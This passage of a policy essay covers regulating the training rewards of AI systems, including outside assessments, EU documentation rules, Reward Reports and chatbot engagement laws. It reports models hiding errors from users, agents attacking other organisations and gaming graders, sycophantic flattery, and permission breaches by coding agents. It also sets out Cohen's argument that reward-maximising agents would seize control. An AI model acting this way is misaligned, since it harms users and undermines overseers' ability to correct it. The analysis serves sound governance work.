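UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Apollo's access covers code, datasets, intermediate snapshots, and the results of reinforcement learning runs with rewards and available reasoning traces. Apollo could therefore compare the rewards that subversive and ordinary attempts received on the same task. If its sample contained no subversion, the 3/*n* bound would apply, and Apollo could conclude only that subversion was rare.

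UA.News mentions an earlier finding by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, left notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July 2026 and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. The two findings are compatible, since hiding errors is much less serious than catastrophic scheming, but training records can supply evidence like these notes that a test of the final model can miss.

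OpenAI controls much of what Apollo can see. The assessment covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

The limits on publication are similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply to suppress a bad result. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions. Readers might still have to accept a finding without seeing the evidence behind it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic had also sought significant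 control over what outside evaluators publish, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about trade secrets.

Critics say the arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

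For the claim about training, the choice of runs probably matters more than access to Slack. Rewards and transcripts are the best evidence of what training encouraged, but Apollo can't find an incentive in a run it never sees. A favourable result would also cover only subversion. An agent that deletes a customer's backups to finish a task isn't undermining anyone's control over it, so OpenAI's claim could be true even if training had rewarded that behaviour.

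In a parallel project, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December studying how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they can read raw reasoning traces and many training transcripts, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

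### Measuring people's incentives

Staff incentives are easier to measure, because contracts state most of the terms. Economists commonly use two figures to measure how sensitive pay is to the share price and its volatility. Delta is the change in the value of a person's holdings when the share price rises by 1%, so someone with a high delta gains and loses along with the owners. Vega is the change in that value when the volatility of the share price (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) rises by one percentage point. Someone with a high vega gains when the price becomes less predictable, even if it is no higher on average.

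Take an employee with $10 million of shares and another with $10 million of five-year options struck at today's price. If volatility is 50%, the standard Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, ignoring interest and dividends, gives:

| | Delta | Vega |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $100,000 | $0 |
| Options | about $168,000 | about $180,000 |

To calculate these figures, a regulator needs each person's holdings, strike prices and expiry dates, and an estimate of volatility. That estimate is largely guesswork for a private company whose shares have no daily price. The formula also assumes that prices move smoothly, but a disaster would probably cause a sudden fall.

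Neither figure includes harm to outsiders. Shares have a vega of zero in the table, although limited liability makes them a little like options on the whole company. Neither figure would include a bonus for launching by a certain date, so the regulator would have to record separately how much each person would lose from a delay.

The obvious measures of deferred pay are the share deferred and the average wait, but they can mislead even when used together. Suppose a manager earns $1 million and gets $400,000 now and $200,000 at the end of each of the next three years. 60% of her pay is deferred, and the average wait across her total pay is 1.2 years. Another manager gets $600,000 now and $400,000 after three years. Only 40% of his pay is deferred, but the average wait is the same. If the damage from a launch takes two and a half years to appear, she can still lose $200,000, while he can still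 lose $400,000.

A better measure is the amount still unpaid when the harm is likely to come to light. For AI, how long that takes is very uncertain. The attack on Hugging Face came to light within days, but a dangerous habit might go unnoticed until customers had used a model for months. The unpaid amount also matters only if the contract lets the company cancel it. Otherwise, the manager gets the same money later, whatever happens.

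## Duties to document training objectives, and who may inspect them

Regulators need the developer's records to make most of these measurements. The European Union already requires AI companies to document what their products are "designed to optimise for". American laws and agreements have focused instead on risks and safety procedures.

### What the EU requires

The phrase appears in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are products with sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. *Annex IV* of the Act requires the maker of such a system to document, among other things, what the system is designed to optimise for, the reasons for the main design choices, the foreseeable unintended outcomes, and why the performance metrics are appropriate. The maker must also record relevant changes over the system's life. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting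 AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under Annex XI, which has applied since August 2025. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the annex's requirements as a form. The developer describes the stages of training, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for" in a recommended 400 words, then explains how and why it made those choices in a further 200.

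The form's sample answer is precise about the first stage of training and vague about the second. The hypothetical model first learns to predict the next word using cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error. It then trains on human preferences "to align the model with human values" and make it more useful. A developer could describe a coding agent just as vaguely by writing that reinforcement learning taught it to complete software tasks. That answer would omit the penalty for getting caught and the credit for stopping, which determined whether training encouraged the forbidden attempt in the password example.

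The developer must keep each version of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, but few people will see it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives it only on request and may request only the items strictly necessary for its work. National authorities must go through the AI Office. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information but does not require them to.

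Companies that build products on a model do not receive the form's section on training. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that builds a recruitment system on another developer's model will have to document what its system is designed to optimise for, but it will not be entitled to see the developer's answer on the form about the model. It can request further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer normally has 14 days to reply and can protect its trade secrets.

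### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and can use formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

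The Commission can demand much more information than the form covers. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request a developer's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. It must state its purpose and legal basis, and the developer must answer. The Commission could plausibly use this power to obtain graders or training records if it could explain why it needed them.

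Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Mondaq divides the requests into two groups. One concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Neither group was specifically about training rewards.

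The EU asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their models attacked other organisations during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported no finding of a breach and no sanction.

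Hardwareluxx also reports that experts doubt the AI Act covers the July attack on Hugging Face, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a product reaches the market. A Commission official argues that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Most training takes place before release and harms nobody outside the company, so if the experts are right, the Commission may have to wait for a release before it can ask about the training reward.

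### Reward Reports

The training objective takes up a few lines of the EU form, but it is the main subject of the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022. They compare these reports with model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. Designers write model cards and datasheets after the model or dataset has been made, but they would start a Reward Report before deployment and keep revising it.

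A reward report, as described in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has six headings: system details, optimisation intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and system maintenance. "Institutional interface" covers the organisations and people the system affects and what recourse they have. The paper's blank template has spaces to record the dates when a reward function is active, how far ahead the system plans, and why the designers preferred a learning system to hand-written rules.

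Gilbert and colleagues name three audiences for these reports: trade and commerce regulators, agencies that set standards, and civil society organisations that study unexpected effects. Because a report records the designs the company rejected, a competition regulator could check whether one of them would have restricted competition less. People harmed by a system could use the report in court as a "design receipt" linking the harm to a decision.

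The maintenance section sets a schedule for updates, lists events that trigger an early update, and logs changes. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) extends the idea to systems that don't use reinforcement learning but that their designers keep adjusting after release.

Gilbert and colleagues had in mind systems such as video recommendation and traffic control, with a separate report for each deployment. For a coding agent, the report would have to start with training. A short entry might look like this, with invented details:

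| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Coding agent; grader version 14, active since March 2 |
| Optimisation intent | Fix reported bugs without exceeding permissions. We track the share of bugs fixed and the share of planted breaches that our monitor detects. Known failure: copying answers from cached files |
| Institutional interface | Customers whose code the agent edits; they can report damage to the safety team |
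| Implementation | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0. A detected breach cancels this and costs 1. Stopping earns 0.2 if a reviewer confirms that the task is blocked. We rejected zero for stopping because breaches then scored better |
| Evaluation | On 500 blocked tasks, the agent stopped 430 times and attempted a breach 70 times |
| System maintenance | Monthly review; immediate review if detection falls below 20%. April 9: removed 212 tasks that needed internet access |

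An inspector could check the 20% trigger against the reward. If a forbidden attempt succeeds 30% of the time, stopping scores better on average as long as the monitor detects more than about 8% of breaches, so the trigger leaves a reasonable margin. But if a more capable model succeeds 60% of the time, the monitor would have to detect more than 25% of them. At a detection rate of 22%, breaches would earn more than stopping without setting off the trigger. The developer should therefore also review the reward whenever the model's success rate changes much.

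### American laws and promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering the model's intended uses, the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state. None of these duties specifically covers training rewards. The framework must address the risks of using models internally, and a developer might mention training rewards there, but it can redact trade secrets from what it publishes.

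New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. In either state, a regulator might learn about a bad reward from an incident report if the developer has worked out the cause by then, but that would usually be too late to prevent the first accident.

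The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should monitor a model's alignment during training and after release, so an auditor would have a good reason to examine rewards. However, the auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

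Anthropic has also shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm.

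Baker Botts lists no duty in the bill specific to training rewards. An evaluator who reviews the whole developer could ask about them. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation. If Congress passed it in this form, states might not be able to require what it leaves out, so its evaluators' access would matter more. As of November 5, 2026, the bill was still an early private draft, competing with several other proposals.

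### Secrecy

Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep graders secret. A good set of tasks and graders is expensive to build, and a competitor who obtained it could train on it immediately. The EU therefore lets officials see the information but obliges them to protect it. This makes inspection possible but excludes the independent researchers and civil society groups that Gilbert and colleagues wanted to include.

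Publishing a grader could also make it easier to exploit. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had read about their benchmark's checks in a public paper, and Højmark and colleagues changed models' behaviour by training them on documents about a fictional grader. A detailed public report might enter the next model's training data and teach that model how to get a high score. A sensible compromise would be to publish the general form of the reward and its known failures, and show the code only to the regulator and approved outside assessors.

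### Too many graders and too few inspectors

A developer may use thousands of graders and change them every week. Amazon's system supported 122 training runs in two weeks, and a 400-word description of each would have added up to almost 50,000 words. Few officials would read that many, and much of the text would be out of date by the time they finished.

Most graders are computer code, so a developer can store every version automatically at little cost. A regulator could require this archive along with a short summary, then inspect a random sample of graders. If an inspector found no serious flaws in 60 graders, the 3/*n* bound would put the share with serious flaws below about 5%. At two graders a day, the inspection would take six weeks. Finding rarer flaws would require a much larger sample, so the inspector would also have to choose some graders by risk, starting with those used for hacking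 tasks or those the developer has changed most often.

Even this modest programme needs people who can read graders and recognise their flaws. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Outside assessors can help, but their work is labour-intensive. Apollo is using six people for four months to examine a limited set of claims about one developer.

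Employees already know where many of the problems are. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announces a secure tool for people working at AI companies to report possible violations. A tip about one badly designed grader could save an inspector weeks of sampling, although staff who hold equity have a financial reason to stay quiet.

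### Intentions on paper

A developer that follows the EU's Code must send the AI Office a description of how it intends each of its most powerful models to behave, including the model's principles and how it should handle conflicting instructions. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that the description must cover every intended behaviour that significantly affects the model's most serious risks. It notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude contained no principles about the model's autonomy, and suggests that the AI Office look for such omissions by comparing the description with the company's advertisements and evaluations.

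A complete description would still not prove that training had worked. OpenAI tells its models in a published specification not to be sycophantic, yet it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, because the update flattered users. OpenAI could still use the specification as a standard for recognising the failure.

A developer's statement of intended behavior could be more useful alongside the reward. If the developer intends its model to respect permissions but its grader gives full marks to a patch obtained by breaking them, an inspector can find the contradiction without running the model. To learn how much the contradiction matters, the inspector needs evidence of its effects, such as how often the model tries to bypass permissions that block a task. A documentation duty should require those results as well as the developer's explanation of its choices.

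### Detailed rules or general principles

Detailed rules on training rewards would be easier to enforce than a general principle against encouraging inappropriate risk, but the rules, like the rewards, may not measure exactly what their authors want.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained by reinforcement learning would find loopholes in regulations, using 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 of them, they took a real regulation with a known loophole and removed the amendment that had closed it. One of these regulations was a US rule that lets company insiders trade shares under plans made in advance.

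The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is fairly small and open. It received the rule and a scoring guide and proposed a strategy, and another model simulated the results and scored them. The researchers never told the first model to look for loopholes, but a strategy that beat the previous best score earned extra reward. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, they amended the rules to prohibit it, and later strategies that broke the prohibition earned no reward. By the end, the model had found 61.25% of the known loopholes in the real regulations. After the researchers closed a loophole, it tended to look for subtler ones.

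Training explains only part of the result. The same number of strategies from the untrained model covered 53.75% of the known loopholes. The model may also have read about some of the real cases before the experiment. The untrained model's result is a concern for anyone drafting a rule, because it means an ordinary model can find many of the gaps without special training.

The rule suggested earlier, that breaking permissions should not earn more reward on average than stopping, also has a gap. Suppose stopping scores zero. If the average covers all tasks, a developer could comply even if a breach averages −0.3 on 900 tasks and +0.3 on the other 100. The overall average would be −0.24, but training would still encourage breaches on those 100 tasks. To close the gap, the rule would have to apply to each task separately. Liu and colleagues suggest using loophole-finding models to audit rules,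 and a regulator could audit a rule this way before adopting it.

A general principle would cover the 100 bad tasks without redrafting, but someone at the regulator would have to notice them and defend that judgment in court. The experiment did not test principles, because its simulated rules came with fixed scoring guides and no official could reject a strategy for obviously defeating a rule's purpose. The results are a good reason not to rely on detailed rules alone, but they don't show how well principles would work with the few experts that regulators have.

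### Models or whole developers

The EU applies its strictest duties to certain models, including those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. They cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a bill California was then considering. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability with relatively little computing power, so a compute threshold may miss some of the models whose training rewards matter most.

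Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing each year, and looking at each company's activities as a whole. This approach suits the regulation of training rewards, since a developer may use the same grader for several models, some of which it may never release. It would also let an inspector follow a flawed grader from one project to the next. However, a small company could train a dangerous agent from somebody else's open model and stay below the spending threshold. Their proposal leaves some room for rules about particular models and uses, which could cover such cases.

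Regulating only the companies that adapt a model could make some of the resulting products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and the specialists who turn its technology into products. Each chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. In one example with three specialists, a minimum safety standard that applied only to them left two of the three products less safe than they would have been without regulation.

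This result can happen when the minimum is lower than the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. Suppose, on an invented scale, that without regulation the developer delivers a model with a safety level of 6 and a specialist raises it to 8. The regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 7. The developer knows that the specialist must now pay to reach 7 whatever model it receives, so the developer saves money by delivering a model at 4. The specialist spends its budget raising the model from 4 to 7, which leaves it less safe than the 8 it would have reached without regulation.

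This is a theoretical model, and real developers also care about their reputations and their largest customers. But it adds to the concern about the recruitment company that has to document a system built on someone else's model. If regulators checked only the finished system, the developer would have less reason to fix a bad training reward, and the recruitment company would have to deal with the resulting behaviour without knowing its cause.

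## Laws against AI designed to maximise engagement or dependence

Documentation duties let a developer choose any objective it is willing to describe. Lawmakers have come closest to restricting that choice for consumer chatbots, because they worry that companies build them to keep people talking. China forbids providers from designing companion services that induce emotional dependence. California legislators wrote limits on optimising engagement into three bills, but neither of the chatbot laws they enacted contains those limits.

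### How approval can reward flattery

A chatbot's training reward often combines several scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one grader scores the quality of an answer and another predicts whether the user will approve of it, with a weight *w* on approval and 1 − *w* on quality. A user asks whether to leave his job to sell a doubtful invention. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. Flattery earns the higher reward if

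*w* > 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) ≈ 0.46.

At a weight of 0.44, training still favours candour. If the developer also gives the chatbot a memory of each user, its flattery becomes more personal and the approval score rises to 1. The threshold then falls to about 0.43, so the same weight now favours flattery. A developer that tested the new weight and the memory separately could have found nothing wrong with either.

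If a model were rewarded for time spent, an answer that settles a question in one minute would score worse than one that leads to ten more messages. This measure also can't distinguish a satisfied user from one who is struggling to stop.

Users may not correct the problem themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, cites a Stanford study in which AI validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. In the study, a single conversation with a flattering AI left people more certain they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. They also trusted the AI more and wanted to use it more.

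### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company published an explanation a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models on a mixture of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

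Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. No release test measured sycophancy. The live comparison was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the reward, so a model that had learned to collect approval would be expected to do well on it.

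By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw the problem in early use. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics were good.

### China's rule on design

Five Chinese agencies published the Interim Measures on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), and the measures took effect on July 15. They cover services that simulate a person's personality and communication style and sustain an emotional interaction. According to a summary in the law and policy journal Just Security, providers must not design these services to induce emotional dependence or replace real relationships, whatever the user's age. Customer service,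 question-answering tools and work assistants are exempt if they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

This rule is mainly about the company's purpose. A training reward for hours of conversation, or an internal target for users' attachment, would be strong evidence of a breach. A company that trained its model only on users' approval could answer that it was trying to please its customers, even if many of them became dependent. OpenAI could have defended the GPT-4o update the same way.

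Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they do not comply. However, liability does not make it easier to prove that a company had a forbidden purpose when the company disputes it.

### California's retreat from objectives

California's bills moved from the chatbot's aims towards its conduct:

| Bill | Wording on engagement or flattery | Outcome |
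|---|---|---|
| SB 243, July 2025 version | No rewards "at unpredictable intervals"; no "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" | Clause dropped before passage |
| AB 1064, September 2025 | No "optimizing engagement" in a way that overrides safety guardrails | Vetoed |
| AB 2023, April 2026 | No excessive validation with the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement" | Test absent from the law enacted that year |
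| SB 1119, September 2026 | No "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | Enacted |

The rewards in SB 243 were given to the user, not to the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that sends unprompted messages such as "I miss you". Message logs could have proved that a company used this feature, but it would have been harder to prove that a chatbot encouraged "increased engagement", since almost any good answer might do so.

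The enacted version, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), instead requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicide-related content and to tell users they are talking to AI if they might otherwise be misled. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

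AB 1064 came closer to regulating an objective. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, including putting engagement ahead of safety. A regulator would not have had to prove that the company intended such conduct or that it had occurred. But a user can probably coax almost any chatbot into flattery, so few companies could have been confident of complying. In his veto message, printed in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom warned that the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

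OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, but paused it. AB 2023 and SB 1119 both built on that proposal. Unlike SB 1119, AB 2023 had a purpose-or-effect standard, which would have made a company's own product tests useful evidence, because they can show whether a more flattering version increased use.

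SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that admit children to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from flattering them excessively, suggesting that they need to return frequently or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. It also requires default settings that turn off notifications and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day.

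An investigator could check those settings by opening a child's account and look for forbidden conduct in test conversations, without seeing the training reward. But one flattering reply wouldn't prove a breach, because the company only has to take reasonable measures. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its requirements cannot be enforced until July 1 (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, 2026). It also deletes SB 243's protections for known minors, apparently from January, which would leave six months with no required break reminders. The first independent audits are not due until 2029.

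A companion law for social media, AB 1709, bans features such as autoplay for users under 16. Feature bans are easy to check, but companies can replace a banned feature with a new one that has the same effect. States have also used older laws to challenge the purpose behind such features. In August 2026 Meta settled a suit by California and 28 other states alleging that it deliberately designed features to addict children. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. The settlement left open whether the states could have proved that purpose at trial.

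### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

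The ban on manipulation is hard to apply to engagement because a regulator has to prove that a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded a user to stop taking necessary medication might meet that test. A chatbot that kept ten million people talking for an extra 20 minutes a day probably would not, unless the regulator could connect the extra time to significant harm.

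The EU has acted faster against addictive design under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme in the EU and that August made a binding commitment not to bring it back. The Commission could see the points scheme in the app, whereas users cannot see a reward used in training. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is expected to address addictive design more generally.

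### Speech, vagueness and popular products

Critics call the Californian package a "First Amendment nightmare", according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*. The objection has some force against a rule on flattery, because such a rule restricts what a chatbot may express. American courts have not settled how far the constitution protects chatbot output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the company behind Character.AI, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A ban on using minutes of conversation as a training reward might be easier to defend, because it doesn't single out any message. A company could still argue that deciding how its chatbot talks is a form of expression.

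The vagueness objection hurt AB 1064 more, because the bill also barred chatbots from putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. Trade groups asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks if Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. Critics also said the rule would make companies and regulators arbiters of fact, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

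A regulator can measure one kind of sycophancy without deciding what is true. It could ask a chatbot 1,000 yes-or-no factual questions twice, once from a user who believes the answer is yes and once from a user who believes it is no. If the chatbot agrees with both users on 300 questions, it has given at least 300 wrong answers, whichever user was right. This test wouldn't help with praise for a poem or advice about a quarrel, where "disproportionate to the context" is still a matter of judgment.

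The trade groups also objected that these laws cover general-purpose models, and warned that students could lose tutors and translation tools. The committee that reviewed SB 243 replied that people form intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots too. Both points are reasonable. Someone who uses a language tutor every day may be getting what she wants, so frequent use is weak evidence of harm. California's two-hour default applies equally to homework and companionship, although a parent can change it. Rules about conduct, such as the one against telling a child to come back often, put fewer restrictions on products that people use because they work.

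### What carries over to autonomous agents

Most of these rules would not apply to a coding agent. SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which Adam's Law also uses, excludes bots used only for purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, and China's measures exempt work assistants. Extending the ban on engagement objectives to agents would achieve little, because an agent scored on passing tests earns no reward for keeping a user's attention.

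The problem with approval also applies to agents. A customer may give a thumbs-down to an agent that reports a blocked task and a thumbs-up to one that finishes it by breaking a rule the customer never sees. Training on that feedback would favour the same forbidden attempts as training with a grader that gives no credit for stopping. The customer may also have no reason to object, since an agent's worst damage can fall on someone else.

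OpenAI found the sycophancy problem in GPT-4o within days, partly because so many people used ChatGPT. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A regulator can't count on a rare failure by an agent being found that quickly, and restoring an earlier model would not recover a customer's deleted files or stolen data.

The part of Adam's Law most useful for regulating agents may be its duty to assess a new or substantially modified chatbot, and reduce any risks found, before it reaches users. A version for agents would have to apply earlier, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested inside a company.

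## Restricting the training objectives of highly capable agents

The strictest proposal for autonomous agents would apply before anyone builds them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, calls for a ban on developing sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and for strict controls on the resources needed to make them. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, co-wrote the article. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed milder guidelines, under which training could continue once the developer had set out evidence that it was safe.

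### What the ban would cover

Michael Cohen, the article's lead author, discussed the definition in an interview the Center for AI Policy recorded in September 2024. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time. The main example is an agent trained with reinforcement learning to maximise its reward over a long period.

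People control an agent's reward and can withhold it. Cohen argues that a very capable agent would be good at maximising reward, and that maximising it reliably means removing anything that might interrupt it, including the people in charge. The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, gathers information when the benefit justifies it, and loses little by experimenting with its own inputs. It also assumes that the agent does not rule out that tampering with the reward signal would be worthwhile, and that some course of action open to it is likely to succeed.

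The condition about tampering is the easiest to doubt. If *Reward is not the optimization target* is right, a trained network may have no hypotheses about reward. Cohen expects otherwise because an agent that considers many hypotheses about what earns reward should do better in a complicated world, so developers who select for performance would tend to get such an agent. Consistent with his prediction, o3 became more sensitive to beliefs about its grader as training went on, but the evidence comes mostly from short coding tasks.

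### Why long horizons matter

Reinforcement learning software often discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps later by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Rewards much further away than the agent's effective horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) steps, therefore count for little.

Take an agent that earns 0.5 per step on average while people control its reward. It could instead spend *n* steps gaining control, earning nothing in the meantime, and then give itself 1 at every later step. If both totals are multiplied by 1 − γ, carrying on is worth 0.5 and taking control is worth γⁿ. The numbers are invented:

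| γ | Effective horizon | Value if control takes 10 steps | Value if control takes 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Taking control scores better wherever the value is above 0.5. With a horizon of 100 steps, the quick plan still has value but the slow one has none. A legal limit on horizons would therefore do little to restrain an agent capable enough to act fast.

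The chance of success matters too. If failure means a permanent shutdown, an attempt with a 40% chance of success is worth at most 0.4, and no planning horizon, however long, makes it worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues therefore combine a test of the objective with a test of capability. A chess program, for example, plans many moves ahead but has no way to take control of anything.

### How a regulator would find such agents

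Cohen and colleagues think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. A tester can't safely give a dangerous agent a real chance to escape control, and a capable agent may recognise a fake one. Cohen warns that a testing method could work in hundreds of published experiments and then fail with the first agent that recognises the test.

A regulator would therefore have to examine the inputs used to build an agent. Cohen and colleagues propose compulsory reporting and controls on production. In the interview, Cohen suggests listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, estimating how much computing power and what kind of training would produce them, and prohibiting that kind of training above that amount of computing power. He calls computing power a crude measure and gives no firm threshold, mentioning figures from 10 to the "20 something" operations up to perhaps 10 to the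 "30 something". Other countries could adopt the same rules under a treaty with compliance checks, and those that did not could lose access to the necessary hardware.

An inspector might start with the power and chip records of large data centres, which are hard to hide. She could then read the training code, which would show whether later results affect the reward for earlier actions, but not whether a grader is any good.

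### Objections to a ban

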